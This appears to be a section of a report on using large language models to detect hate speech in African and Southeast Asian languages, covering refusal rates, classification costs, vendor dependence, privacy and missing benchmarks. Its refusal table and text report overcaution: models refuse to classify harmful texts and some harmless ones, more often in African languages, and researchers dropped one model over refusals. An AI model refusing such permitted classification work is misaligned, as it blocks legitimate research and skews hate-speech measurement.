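Safety training can stop a model from classifying hateful text. Azime and colleagues found this when they looked for a model to judge chatbots' answers to their requests. They retried each blocked request up to three times before counting it as a refusal.

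| | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Harmless, English | Harmless, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% | 3% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the harmful requests were about fraud, violence and other crimes, so refusal rates for hateful posts could be lower. The difference between languages is still a concern, because Gemini refused harmful requests about seven times as often in African languages as in English, and someone who tested it only in English would not have expected this.

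Models are most likely to refuse harmful texts, so a researcher who leaves out refused posts will underestimate how much hate there is. Counting every refusal as hate would not solve this, because hate is so rare that most refused posts could still be harmless.

Users can choose a model that refuses less. Ng and colleagues chose the regional model SEA-LION to write their additional tests because it refused less. But a company can at any time change how often its model refuses.

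### Cost

Providers usually charge by the token, so the cost of classifying a post depends on the length of the whole prompt:

cost = number of posts × tokens per prompt × price per token

A definition and a short post might take 250 tokens, and 20 examples might add 1,000. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the table uses $1 per million tokens as an illustration. It ignores the cost of the model's answer, which is small if the model returns only a label.

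| | No examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One post | $0.00025 | $0.00125 |
| A day of Nigerian Twitter (920,000 tweets) | $230 | $1,150 |
| A day of all Twitter (375 million tweets) | $94,000 | $469,000 |

At NaijaHate's wage, a person who reads 100 tweets an hour costs 12 cents per tweet, nearly 500 times as much as prompting the model without examples. A university could afford to classify a sample of posts with the model, and a platform could afford to check posts in a smaller language, but checking every post on a large platform would be expensive. Posts also cost more to classify in languages that the software splits into many short tokens, which are often the under-resourced ones.

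Researchers already limit their tests because of cost. Azime and colleagues used five versions of each prompt with open models but only one with paid models. They also stopped testing Claude Fable 5 as a judge because they were paying for so many refusals.

A small classifier could reduce the cost by scoring every post and passing only the highest-scoring ones to a large model. According to internal numbers, a 270-million-parameter classifier from Azime and colleagues did about as well as models up to 30 times larger. It was trained largely on requests written by a language model, so a similar method might produce hate speech classifiers for languages with few labelled posts. Native speakers would still need to check the examples.

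### Dependence on a vendor

Researchers who replace Perspective with a commercial language model would again depend on a company that can retrain or withdraw the model. The company may also leave important details out of its documentation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did not mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a study of long posts could have missed any abuse that appeared after that point.

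Sending posts to a company also raises privacy concerns, especially if the posts come from private groups or people in danger. Azime and colleagues used only providers that do not train their models on submitted text. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an open model on their own computers. The good result for AfriqueQwen3.5 suggests that open models are becoming a realistic option for some African languages, although nobody has shown that it detects hate in ordinary posts as well as it does harmful requests.

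### Languages without a test

Prompting gives speakers of most languages something to try, which is better than having no tool. It works best in widely used languages such as Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili, where GPT-4o reached 85% with 20 examples. Even there, the scores come from test sets, and GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged many random tweets as hate speech.

For most languages, there is no test of how well prompting works. *SEAHateCheck* does not include Burmese, Khmer or Lao. *AfriHate* does not include Ewe, Luganda, Nyanja, Shona or Wolof, and the two 2026 benchmarks that cover these five African languages test chatbot conversations instead of social media posts.

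A model's general ability in a language is at best a rough guide to how well it detects hate speech in that language. Sabadin and colleagues found near-chance results even in Arabic, which models know well. It is still reasonable to expect worse detection in languages that models know less well, such as Wolof. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that GPT-4o understood Wolof worse than larger African languages such as Swahili, Zulu and Hausa. One large collection of web text contains 5 megabytes of Wolof and 2,400 of Swahili.

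A basic test need not cost much, and it could at least show that a model is useless in a language. Ng and colleagues had native speakers check about 4,100 sentences per language, three times each. At NaijaHate's pay rate and 100 sentences an hour, this would cost about $1,500, plus correcting the translations.

The method requires usable machine translation or people who can translate the sentences. Abdullahi and colleagues planned to include Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, but had to leave it out because the machine translations had an average quality score below 1 out of 100.
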